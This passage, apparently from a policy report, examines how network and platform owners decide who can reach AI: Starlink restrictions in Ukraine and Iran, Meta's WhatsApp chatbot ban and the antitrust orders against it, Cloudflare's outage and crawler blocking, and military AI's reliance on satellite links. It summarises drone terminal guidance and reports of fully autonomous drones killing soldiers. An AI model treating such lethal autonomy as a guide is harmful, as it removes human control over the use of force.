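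On 24 July Ukraine's security service said it had broken up a group in Kyiv that had activated 76 Starlink terminals with fake passports and the help of an unwitting postal worker. A day later it detained a man in Dnipro on suspicion of registering more than 1,000, the largest scheme reported by then, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026). He had worked through post offices, using straw buyers' personal details (Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains russian agent in Dnipro*).

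When the authorities expose such an agent, they can block every terminal registered through that person. The list is therefore much better than a geofence at removing Russian users after the fact, though it still depends on police work to find them. Khimich argued that the problem has no full solution, because any service civilians can freely buy will always be open to military abuse. Restricting civilian purchases would hurt the people the list is meant to protect. A thousand fraudulent terminals is a serious leak, but traffic evidence suggests Russia still had far less access than in January, at least through the first weeks.

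### Iran, Gaza and the scam compounds

Iran's government cut the country off from the internet on the evening of 8 January 2026, during mass protests. Traffic stayed near zero for most of the next two and a half weeks, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). Some Iranians stayed online through Starlink. Activists had been smuggling terminals into the country since 2022 with the help of a US sanctions exemption, and they estimated that about 50,000 were there.

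*You Can't Block Space Internet* (Uren, 2026) recounts that SpaceX waived subscription fees and that Starlink terminals in Iran began working the day after President Trump said he would talk to Musk about restoring access. The company gave no public explanation. Iran had outlawed the terminals the year before, and it used drones to find them, confiscated those it found and jammed their signals, with partial success. It also transmitted false navigation signals, which make a terminal miscalculate its position and aim badly.

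Iran's government could object to Starlink through the ITU board that applies the international radio rules, which had put the company's service in Iran on its agenda in 2024. Iranians who lost the free service, or whom the police caught with a terminal, had no comparable forum in which to question SpaceX. Even if ten people had shared each terminal, fewer than one in 150 of Iran's roughly 90 million inhabitants would have been online that way. But users' videos still reached foreign media, which made the service more important than its number of users would suggest.

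In Gaza, SpaceX deferred to Israel's objections. In October 2023 Musk offered to connect recognised aid organisations there, and Israel's communications minister, Shlomo Karhi, vowed to fight the plan, saying Hamas would use the service. The next month Musk agreed that Starlink would operate in Gaza only with Israel's approval, so aid groups could not expect SpaceX to connect them if Israel refused. In February 2024 Israel approved Starlink for a field hospital run by the United Arab Emirates in Rafah, and in July Musk announced that a hospital in Gaza was online.

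Criminal gangs run online fraud on an industrial scale from scam compounds in South-East Asia, and they used Starlink when local internet providers cut them off. Uren wrote that SpaceX let the problem fester until a US congressional committee announced an investigation. Within a week, the company said it had "proactively disabled" 2,500 terminals near suspected compounds. It evidently chose them by location, so a few may have belonged to neighbours uninvolved in fraud. SpaceX could check its account records before disabling a terminal, but Uren mentions no way for an owner to request a review afterwards.

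### When selective refusal does good

The case for choosing users individually is strongest in Ukraine. Geofencing the occupied territories would have cut off advancing Ukrainian soldiers, as happened around Kherson, and leaving the network open had let Russia guide drones onto trains and lorries. The list denied service to most of the invading army and kept it for most of the defenders. The government responsible for the territory asked for the list, published a resolution and gave a reason that anyone could assess, which are considerable advantages over an unexplained order from Musk to his engineers.

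Supporters can make a similar argument about Iran, where a private network that the state could not switch off helped protesters show the world what was happening. The Space Review's *When Iran took the Internet hostage, Elon Musk held the keys* accepted that benefit but objected that companies such as SpaceX now have state-like power without the same accountability. It also criticised democratic governments for welcoming the results while insisting the decisions belonged to the companies.

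That objection shows that Iranians had no assurance of keeping the service, though not that SpaceX should have left them offline. The company defied Iran's ban and respected Israel's, and both choices suited Washington. It acted on the scam compounds when Congress took an interest. Uren described SpaceX as reactive to political pressure, which fits all three cases better than a general principle about who deserves a connection. People whose cause has no powerful supporters in the United States cannot count on similar treatment.

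A government can also use this technique to silence its own population. Iran began a second shutdown on 28 February 2026, as military strikes on the country escalated, and the blackout lasted 88 days. Cloudflare's measurements supported reports that the authorities had kept the network running but filtered it, using whitelists of approved websites and "white SIM cards" for selected users. Iranians without such a card were offline because the government had not selected them.

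## Network owners begin to decide which AI people can reach, 2025 to 2026

When SpaceX disconnected somebody, that person lost AI along with everything else online. In 2025 some companies began to make decisions about AI services in particular, and Meta made the most far-reaching one when it removed other companies' chatbots from WhatsApp. WhatsApp runs over other firms' networks, so Meta was acting as the owner of a popular messaging app rather than a network. There is no public evidence that an internet provider, satellite operator or cable owner has blocked or slowed a rival's AI to help its own, although several now have the means and a motive.

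### Meta closes WhatsApp to other chatbots

For most of 2025, anyone with WhatsApp could use ChatGPT by sending a message to its number. The messages travelled through the WhatsApp Business API, an interface that lets companies connect their systems to the app, and OpenAI's servers generated the replies. Microsoft's Copilot, the AI search service Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke were also available on WhatsApp. In March 2025 Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to the app and began competing with these companies on a service it controlled.

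On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms for the WhatsApp Business API. Deccan Herald, in *Meta discreetly revises policy to block rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp*, printed the new clause, which bars "AI Providers" from using the interface to offer a chatbot or similar technology as their main product. Meta decides "in its sole discretion" who is an AI provider and what counts as the main product. A bank could still use an AI system to answer its customers' questions. The clause named no company, but it left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp once the ban took full effect on 15 January 2026.

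OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) reported that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. That figure includes everyone who had ever tried it, so fewer people would have been relying on it in January. Users could keep their conversations by linking their phone number to a ChatGPT account before the deadline. Those who missed the notice had no easy way to move their history, because WhatsApp doesn't let users export chats with businesses. The chatbots also lost access to a much larger pool of potential users, since WhatsApp has 3 billion users, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026).

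Most of the 50 million could install the ChatGPT app or open its website, and Meta could not stop them, so WhatsApp was a convenience for them rather than a chokepoint. The ban mattered more to people whose phones had little room for another app, or whose mobile plans, like many in Brazil, did not count WhatsApp against the data allowance. It mattered most to small AI companies. Poke's users talk to it by text message, so when it lost WhatsApp, it lost much of its access to potential customers.

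### Meta's reasons

Meta justified the ban by saying that it had designed the Business API for companies to communicate with their customers, not to distribute chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said the chatbots had "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support". Meta also pointed out that people could find other assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices.

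The claim about load is plausible, because someone who chats with an assistant all evening generates far more messages than someone who receives a boarding pass. But Meta could have limited the messages or charged for them without excluding anyone, and five months later it did start charging. The point about alternatives is reasonable for OpenAI, which has a well-known app, but much less convincing for a start-up that people are unlikely to look for in an app store.

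Meta's position resembled that of the railways in the *Express Cases*, which won because no statute required them to treat every express company alike. Competition law has supplied that kind of rule in Europe and Brazil, at least provisionally.

### Italy and Brazil

Competition authorities can order a company to suspend a practice during an investigation if waiting would do lasting damage. Italy's was the first to use this power against the new terms, announcing its order on 24 December (Italian Competition Authority, *Meta AI*, 2025). It had opened the case in July over a different complaint, that Meta might be "imposing" its assistant on users by pre-installing it, and had widened it in November to cover the ban. The order applied only to effects in Italy. Meta then told AI companies that they could keep serving users there after 15 January, according to TechCrunch's *Brazil orders Meta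 to suspend policy banning third-party AI chatbots from WhatsApp*. They still had to drop their users in France, for example.

In Brazil, 99 per cent of smartphone owners have WhatsApp installed and 97 per cent open it daily or almost daily, according to a technical note by CADE, the country's competition authority, cited in PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move* (2026). Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained to CADE in November 2025, and CADE suspended Meta's new terms on 12 January 2026, three days before the deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update*.

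Meta won an early injunction against the order from a federal court, but the court later lifted it, finding that the ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp. Before CADE's tribunal, Meta argued that chatbots could overload the app's infrastructure and that AI developers did not depend on WhatsApp to compete. The tribunal upheld the order on 4 March.

Meta responded by replacing the ban with a price. From 11 March it would charge $0.0625 for each ordinary reply a chatbot sent through the interface, the same rate as for a marketing message. A user who received ten replies a day would cost the chatbot's owner

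10 × 30 × $0.0625 = $18.75 a month,

before the owner had paid for any computing. That is close to the $20 or so that a typical paid chatbot plan costs, and most people who use chatbots pay nothing. An assistant that answered each question in one long message would pay less than one that chatted back and forth, so the charge also penalised the style of conversation that suits a messaging app.

CADE's tribunal did not accept the charge as compliance. It held that restoring competition meant letting chatbots operate as before, with no added charge for access, because those were the terms when the order was made.

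### The European Commission's order

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. Foo reported for Reuters, in *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp*, that the complaints came from Poke's developer, from a French start-up called Agentik and from a Spanish company. In February 2026 the Commission warned Meta that it might order interim measures. Hancock reported, in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, that Meta offered in March to readmit other assistants in Europe for one year, for a fee, and in May offered a month of free access.

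These offers did not satisfy the Commission. On 9 June it gave Meta five working days to restore access on the terms that had applied before 15 October, including free access for AI assistants. The Commission found that Meta's fee was in practice equivalent to the ban (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said that the Commission had last used its power to impose interim measures in 2019 and that without it the market might have tipped before the case was over.

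The legal reasoning depends on Meta's past conduct. EU law usually requires a dominant firm to share its property with competitors only if they cannot do without it, and OpenAI could clearly survive without WhatsApp. In February 2025, however, in a case about Google's Android Auto system for cars, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed that requirement for platforms that their owners had developed for other companies to use. The Commission described the WhatsApp interface in similar terms, as infrastructure that Meta had built for third parties and previously opened to them. The law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* also stresses Meta's dominance, which the Commission based on WhatsApp's large user base and the difficulty of persuading people to switch.

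This reasoning closely resembles Chief Justice Holt's about the blacksmith and has the same weakness. A company that opens its service to everyone takes on a duty that a more closed rival avoids, so the rule gives the next messaging app a reason never to allow chatbots.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The objection has some merit, since carrying messages costs money and OpenAI can afford to contribute. But it concerns the price, and at least one complainant, Poke, was willing to pay something. Poke told Ferrari and Crofts (2026), in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*, that it was open to "reasonable" charges and would prefer a price per user to a price per message.

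Poke announced its return to WhatsApp in Europe within two days of the order. ChatGPT came back on 13 July after almost six months, but only in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Users there can message it without an account. OpenAI was also launching ChatGPT on the messaging services Viber and, in South Korea, Kakao, which gave it other ways to reach people who prefer to chat in an app they already have.

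Italy closed its case in June because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italian territory, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected the arguments that access was unnecessary, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The findings were provisional, and the investigation was still open. Whatever its outcome, the case would not help users in Lagos or Mumbai.

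### Free AI with a phone plan

India's two largest mobile operators each influenced customers' choice of AI by giving one service away. In July 2025 Airtel offered all of its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, which it valued at 17,000 rupees. In late October its larger competitor, Jio, offered customers on its unlimited 5G plans 18 free months of Google's paid Gemini plan, which it valued at 35,100 rupees. Jio started with those aged 18 to 25 and soon included the rest.

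When a mobile operator gives its customers a free subscription to one AI service, the others remain as easy to reach as before. A Jio customer who prefers ChatGPT can open it at the same speed and with the same data use, but forgoes the free service by choosing it. In 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data according to its content, which ended Facebook's free package of selected websites. A free subscription does not change the price of data, so Airtel and Jio could promote one AI company without zero-rating anything.

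The immediate effect is clearly good for customers, since many of them could not have afforded a paid plan. The possible harm comes later, because people get used to an assistant, store their files and conversations in it, and may stay when the free period ends. For the first Jio customers, that will be in spring 2027. Meanwhile, AI companies without a telephone partner or a lot of money may struggle to find users. Companies with money can respond with their own offers, as OpenAI did in November 2025 when it made its cheaper paid plan, ChatGPT Go, free for a year to anyone in India who signed up, with no operator involved.

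There is little good evidence on how much the bundles changed what people use. Perplexity's app rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in India within days of the Airtel offer, so the offer evidently led people to install it. But the chart reflects recent downloads and covers only iPhones, which a small minority of Indians own. It does not show how many people were still using Perplexity a month later, or whether they had given up ChatGPT. Traffic data like that collected elsewhere by Ericsson and the Princeton researcher could show both, if an operator let somebody publish it.

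In 2020, Google bought about 7.7 per cent of Jio's parent company for digital services, and Meta bought about 10 per cent. Google later bought a little over 1 per cent of Airtel. Google's stake in Jio is far too small for it to dictate which chatbot Jio promotes, but it gives the two companies a reason to work together that Jio does not share with Perplexity or OpenAI.

WhatsApp also shows how quickly a default can turn into a ban. Meta AI was pre-installed in March 2025, and by October Meta had decided to remove competing AI services. An Indian network operator that tried the same would face the country's neutrality rules, but Meta, as the owner of an app, was subject only to competition law.

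### Three hours without Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, the edge network that sits between users and a large share of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. The outage was accidental, but it let outsiders observe what happens when AI companies lose a network layer they normally depend on.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to the system that estimates whether each visitor to a website is a person or a program. The system reads a list of about 60 characteristics, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to machines across its network. At 11:05 GMT engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the list began to return duplicate entries. The list grew past the software's limit of 200. When machines tried to load it, the software crashed and visitors got an error page.

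Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some versions of the list were good and others bad. Websites recovered and failed again every few minutes, which led Cloudflare's engineers to suspect an attack. They installed an older list at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and fixed the remaining problems by 17:06. It was Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. On an older version of its software, the fault gave every visitor a score of zero, the score for an obvious program, so websites that had chosen to block programs also turned away people.

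*Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's monitoring service ThousandEyes, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the social network X among those affected. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separate models, but both relied on Cloudflare's edge network. Someone who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in case one failed therefore lost both, just as a second Starlink dish wouldn't help if SpaceX cut off service. Gemini, which sits behind Google's own edge network, was a better backup that day.

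Some companies got around the outage before Cloudflare had fixed the fault by changing their websites' entries in the internet's address system so that visitors went straight to the companies' own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first such changes at 11:48, when Cloudflare confirmed that it had a problem. X began to fail at around noon, switched to its own servers at about 13:40 and went back to Cloudflare the next day. While X was serving visitors directly, the network delay rose from 4 to 8 milliseconds in Seattle, from 2 to 114 in Dublin and from 1 to 112 in Tokyo. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for a typed question to a chatbot, which may take several seconds to answer, but it would be more noticeable in a spoken conversation.

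Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel for long stretches of the outage, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had also failed. Customers that kept their address records with Cloudflare may therefore have been unable to change them and move their traffic elsewhere. Those that did move lost Cloudflare's protection against attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for them, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

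If Cloudflare deliberately refused to serve an AI company, the company would have to do what X did. The outage suggests that a large, well-prepared firm could be back online within hours, though with slower service abroad, and could then sign up with another edge network. A small firm might take days and be easy to attack in the meantime. The comparison is imperfect because a deliberate refusal might come with notice, and because Cloudflare was trying to restore service during the outage.

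Cloudflare has deliberately dropped customers before, though none was an AI company. In 2017 it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told his staff that he had done so because he woke up in a bad mood, and that nobody should have that power. Cloudflare also dropped the forums 8chan in 2019 and Kiwi Farms in 2022, after pressure over violence and harassment. No law required it to justify any of these decisions.

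### Which AI can read the web

Cloudflare's deliberate decision about AI concerns what AI systems can reach, not who can reach them. AI companies use *crawlers*, programs that automatically fetch web pages, to collect training text and look things up when users ask questions. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers from websites newly joining its network unless the owners chose to let them in. About a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare.

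Before this, a site owner who objected to crawlers mostly relied on robots.txt, a file that lists which programs may fetch which pages, but compliance is voluntary. A block at the edge network is much stronger because Cloudflare discards the request before it reaches the website. Cloudflare identifies crawlers partly by the names they announce and the addresses they use, and partly by the same kind of scoring that failed in November. Cloudflare also began testing a scheme that let websites charge crawlers for each page, with Cloudflare handling the payments.

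Website owners have a strong case for blocking AI systems. A news site pays reporters and earns money when readers visit, and it may lose those visits when an AI system summarises its articles. Owners can also lift the block, but many owners of small sites never change a default, so Cloudflare has in effect decided for them. An AI assistant blocked from enough of these sites gives less detailed or older answers, and its users are unlikely to know why.

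The default affects some AI companies more than others. Google uses the same crawler for its search engine and for the AI summaries above the search results, so a site that blocks it disappears from Google. Very few sites can accept that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity run separate AI crawlers that a site can block with little loss. The default was meant to give publishers more control over AI, but it may strengthen Google, which already dominates search. Cloudflare has complained about Google's use of one crawler for both purposes.

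The boundary between a crawler and a person is also in dispute. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get past blocks and removed it from its list of trusted programs. Perplexity replied that its software fetched pages because users asked for them, which it considered closer to a person opening a browser than to a company copying the web. The argument will matter more as people send AI agents to book tickets or compare prices. An edge network that classes those agents as crawlers can keep them from reaching websites, much as Ukraine can keep a terminal from connecting by leaving it off its verified list.

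### One owner for the connection and the model

SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, has a reason to favour Grok on Starlink. It could block or slow ChatGPT there, or leave it alone and give customers Grok for free. US federal net neutrality rules no longer prevent this.

Giving Grok away seems by far the most likely of the three. Blocking ChatGPT would annoy paying subscribers and endanger SpaceX's profitable connectivity business to help an AI business that was losing money. A free subscription would cost SpaceX little and would resemble what Jio did. The temptation to go further is strongest where customers have no other connection and so cannot leave.

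SpaceX also wants to put data centres in orbit. In January 2026, days before it bought xAI, it asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres, about 90 times as many as the Starlink network had in September. The satellites would have nearly continuous sunlight for power, but cooling them would be difficult because there is no air or water to carry heat away and they can lose it only by radiation. By the standard formula for radiated heat, a panel at 60°C sheds roughly 600 watts per square metre from each side. Each megawatt of chips would therefore need about 800 square metres of panel, before counting the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun, and a large data centre on the ground uses hundreds of megawatts.

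If the plan works, people who want to use a model in orbit will have no other carrier. If SpaceX also rents orbital computers to other AI companies, it could refuse to host those companies as well as refuse to connect their users. Both are possibilities for the 2030s and are not evidence of how SpaceX behaves now.

Technology companies' ownership of undersea cables is more established. Google has stakes in more than 30 of the nearly 600 cables in service. It is the only owner of several, including Dunant, between the United States and France, and Equiano, which runs from Portugal to South Africa. Microsoft and Meta share the Marea cable between Virginia and Spain with the Spanish company Telxius. Amazon announced its first wholly owned transatlantic cable in November 2025, and Meta is planning a cable more than 50,000 kilometres long that would link five continents.

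Counting cables understates these companies' importance, because their cables tend to be the newest and largest. TeleGeography, a research firm that maps the cable network, estimates that Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and other content companies account for roughly three-quarters of the international capacity in use, up from about a tenth in the early 2010s. That share includes capacity they lease from telephone companies.

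A cable owner would find it hard to keep a rival's AI from the public. It can decline to sell capacity to an AI company, but on a busy route like the North Atlantic the company can buy from somebody else. A telephone company that leases a whole fibre in the cable usually runs its own equipment at each end, so the cable's owner has no convenient place to pick out a rival's traffic. Blocking some rivals would also hurt the large cable owners' own investments, since Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Owning cables mostly gives Google cheaper and more reliable capacity than its competitors have. The risk of blocking is greater in places that depend on one cable, such as the Atlantic island of Saint Helena, which got its first in 2023 as a branch of Google's Equiano.

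Like SpaceX, Meta had a popular service and its own AI, and it excluded its competitors. That makes it reasonable to worry about SpaceX, but it is not evidence about Starlink. Researchers could look for that evidence by running the Wehe app's replay test for throttling with a chatbot's traffic on a Starlink connection. The test would reveal a slowdown aimed at ChatGPT, but not a free Grok subscription, which SpaceX would presumably advertise.

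## Which military AI stops working without a link, 2023 to 2026

An army that loses its satellite terminals also loses some of its AI, but how much depends on where that AI runs. Published accounts of wartime cutoffs mostly describe lost video and orders, as *Sound of Silence*, an analysis from the American think tank CEPA, did for the Russian army in February 2026. The effect on AI must be inferred from which systems relied on the same links, and the inference is stronger for some systems than for others.

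Military AI falls into three groups by how much it depends on a link. Some runs in a data centre or command post and needs a link to reach the front. Some runs on a drone that a pilot steers over a link, and takes over only for the last stretch of the flight. A small but growing number of drones carry enough AI to finish a mission on their own.

### Delta and Maven

Delta is the Ukrainian armed forces' shared digital map. A volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, began building it in 2016 and the defence ministry took it over in 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It opens in a web browser on a phone, tablet or laptop. Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers’ across AFU* that then defence minister Denys Shmyhal announced in August 2025 that all data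 exchange in the armed forces would go through Delta.

Delta's AI works mainly on video. *Borrow What Works*, a Modern War Institute article by James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes the process. Drone crews stream their video into Vezha, a video service inside Delta. A program called Avengers watches the streams and flags probable vehicles. A person checks each picture, labels it as precisely as the evidence allows, and adds it to the map with its coordinates, the time and an image. A nearby unit with a suitable weapon and the authority to use it can then attack. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that Avengers finds 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video, in about 2.2 seconds each. In September 2024 the ministry said Avengers was finding about 12,000 pieces of equipment a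 week. The ministry developed Avengers itself, so an outside test might find a lower rate.

Delta stores and processes its data on servers in other countries, which Russian missiles cannot easily reach, but every request has to leave Ukraine and come back. CSIS found that this caused problems where internet access was poor, and that Starlink had eased them at the front. A crew that loses its Starlink terminal can often still fly, because a small drone usually exchanges signals with its pilot directly by radio. But the crew's video no longer reaches Avengers, and the map on its phones stops updating. Units elsewhere can still use Delta but no longer see what that crew was watching. In a cutoff as wide as the one around Kherson, Avengers would presumably keep running abroad but receive no video from the sector where troops most needed it.

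Slowing the connection would do more selective damage, because live video needs much more capacity than text or a still picture. A crew on a heavily throttled connection could still read what others had found but could not send live video for the AI to examine.

Much of what a unit would lose without a link is not AI. Drone crews plan about 106,000 missions a month in Delta, partly to avoid jamming one another, and use it to tell friendly drones from enemy ones. CEPA's *The Heart of War* quotes Illia Malko, who works in drone intelligence, as saying that without such systems "it is practically impossible to wage war today", by which he meant the maps and shared video as a whole. If a unit lost only Avengers, people would have to watch the footage for hours themselves, which is slower and more tiring but possible.

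Soldiers also use general-purpose AI to translate, summarise documents, draft reports and write software, according to the Modern War Institute account. Losing these tools along with the terminal would slow a headquarters but probably would not stop an attack.

The nearest American equivalent to Delta is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. According to the US Army, it processes imagery and full-motion video for commanders. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already uses it. Maven needs a data link from the front to headquarters. Picogrid, which connects field equipment to Maven, advertised its product in 2025 as a live data path from ground sensors and drones to command centres. Data can also flow towards the front. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role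 towards automated targeting* reported that, in trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on over a phone or tablet link.

If the connection to the front fails, Maven can still analyse whatever reaches headquarters by other routes, such as satellite photographs, but a soldier using it on a tablet loses access altogether. In Andreasen's experience, Maven has not given local crews a shared tool as easy to use as Delta, so an American front-line unit probably has less AI to lose in a cutoff than a Ukrainian one. The Modern War Institute article advised the US Army to train with interrupted cloud access and to keep local copies of the map until the connection returned. Those copies would preserve the last known picture, but they would go out of date quickly because they would not show anything that moved after the connection failed.

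### Onboard guidance for the last kilometre

Most small attack drones have a pilot who watches live video and sends back steering commands. This link is most likely to fail on the final approach. Hills and buildings can block the radio signal, and Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers.

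With last-mile guidance, the pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers towards it, whether or not the pilot is still connected. In combat, it can lock on from an average of about a kilometre away. The Kyiv Independent compared it to the focus tracking on a decent camera. Russia has similar weapons. Its Tyuvik drone attacks by itself only after an operator has chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

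After drones with human pilots missed a warehouse in Borysivka in 2025, the Ukrainian soldiers Lipa and Bober attacked it with a more advanced drone, the American-made Bumblebee. The Bumblebee lost the soldiers' signal as it dived, but it kept adjusting its own heading and speed and hit an outside wall, according to a *New York Times Magazine* report excerpted in the AI Incident Database. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

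Sources disagree on how much the guidance helps. CSIS reported that it raised the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, and that even highly skilled pilots managed only 30 to 50 per cent without it. Andreasen found that experienced pilots often preferred to fly the last stretch by hand because they hit more often that way, and turned to automatic tracking when the link was failing. Manufacturers supplied some of the evidence for the CSIS account, and pride may have influenced the pilots in Andreasen's. According to both, the guidance is useful when the link fails.

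Terminal guidance, which lets a drone steer itself to a target it has locked on to, protects the drone much better from jammers than from a network owner. A jammer beside the target works only in the last few hundred metres, after the drone has locked on, whereas an owner can cut the link at any point in the flight. For example, a drone flying 150 kilometres over a satellite link at 120 kilometres an hour would take 75 minutes. If it could guide itself for the last 3 kilometres, the maximum that the Ukrainian company ZIR System gives for its guidance kit, it would do so for 90 seconds, or 2 per cent of the flight. A cutoff at a random moment would therefore have a 98 per cent chance of happening while the drone still depended on its pilot.

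SpaceX cannot disable short-range drones by cutting off Starlink, because a pilot a few kilometres away controls them over a radio link that SpaceX does not own. But the crew loses the information that told it where to look, and an old coordinate can send a drone to an empty field even if its guidance works perfectly.

### Drones that can finish a mission alone

Flying a stored route to a fuel depot takes little AI because the depot does not move, but finding a lorry on a road and choosing to attack it takes much more.

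The best-documented drone that can work without a link is the Hornet, which is made by the American company Perennial Autonomy and has a range of more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September 2026, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance, according to a defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). In 2024 Ukraine had started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones of all kinds, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built or ordered that year. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* noted that in 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still found that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

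The Hornet can find targets without help, but a person still approves them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest drones don’t need Starlink* (2026) describes the operator's job this way, which does not quite fit its headline, because approval needs a connection for long enough to send a picture and receive an answer. A photograph in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) shows a Hornet carrying a Starlink Mini, SpaceX's smallest dish. The drone's AI lets it tolerate a slow or intermittent connection, so throttling and jamming affect it less. Disconnecting it completely before approval would still stop the attack, unless its crew had authorised it to choose targets itself.

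A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass in September that most Ukrainian drones flew to their targets on pre-programmed routes, and that some, sent against high-value targets, remained under active control. The source was not neutral, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, the link matters most for strikes on high-value targets.

Reports of drones with full authority to kill are few and thinly sourced. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer and senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, described a test two years earlier near Chasiv Yar. Ten drones reportedly cut their own communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed this account. In July 2026 a Russian drone with an Nvidia minicomputer killed three Ukrainians,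 in what experts believed were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

A network owner could not have stopped either attack by cutting a connection. Outsiders also have little evidence to check, because a drone that flies without a link may leave no video or operator's log.

### Two dozen boats adrift

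A weapon described as autonomous may still stop when its connection fails. In August 2025 the US Navy was testing two dozen unmanned boats off California when Starlink went down worldwide. The boats drifted for almost an hour while their operators could not reach them, according to internal documents described in the Reuters investigation *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). The outage hit millions of customers, so it was a fault rather than a refusal to serve the Navy.

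The documents do not show why the boats stopped. Their software may have been unable to continue without an operator, or the test's safety rules may have required them to halt, which would be a sensible precaution near a busy coast. If the safety rules stopped them, the same boats might keep going in a war. Either way, the Navy and its suppliers, not SpaceX, had chosen what a boat would do without a connection.

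During a test in April 2025, Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. The Navy's safety report concluded that relying on it had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and also blamed radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Connections dropped again in the weeks before the August failure, for reasons the Navy had not identified.

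Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap network available almost everywhere outweighed the risk of an outage. He was weighing accidental outages, and about those he is probably right, since an hour offline is a nuisance in a test and a tolerable risk in a long campaign. But the drones were meant to strengthen American options in a conflict with China, where an enemy would attack the links on purpose and at the worst possible time.

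### Does autonomy get round the network owner?

Unreliable links give armies a good reason to build weapons that need them less. CSIS found that jamming was one of the main pressures on Ukrainian developers to move target recognition onto the drone itself, using small models that run on cheap chips. Russia lost Starlink in February 2026 and by November was developing both AI drones and its own satellite network, according to *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, published by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) had examined the drone work in April.

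It is much harder to show that network owners' decisions, rather than enemy jamming, caused the shift. Ukraine started buying AI drones in quantity in 2024, two years before the Starshield restrictions, and its officers gave CSIS another strong motive, a shortage of soldiers. Unreliable suppliers also push armies to look for other suppliers. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that by December 2026 NATO members wanted their own satellite networks. Existing alternatives had "massive drawbacks", according to Altman (2026) in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*.

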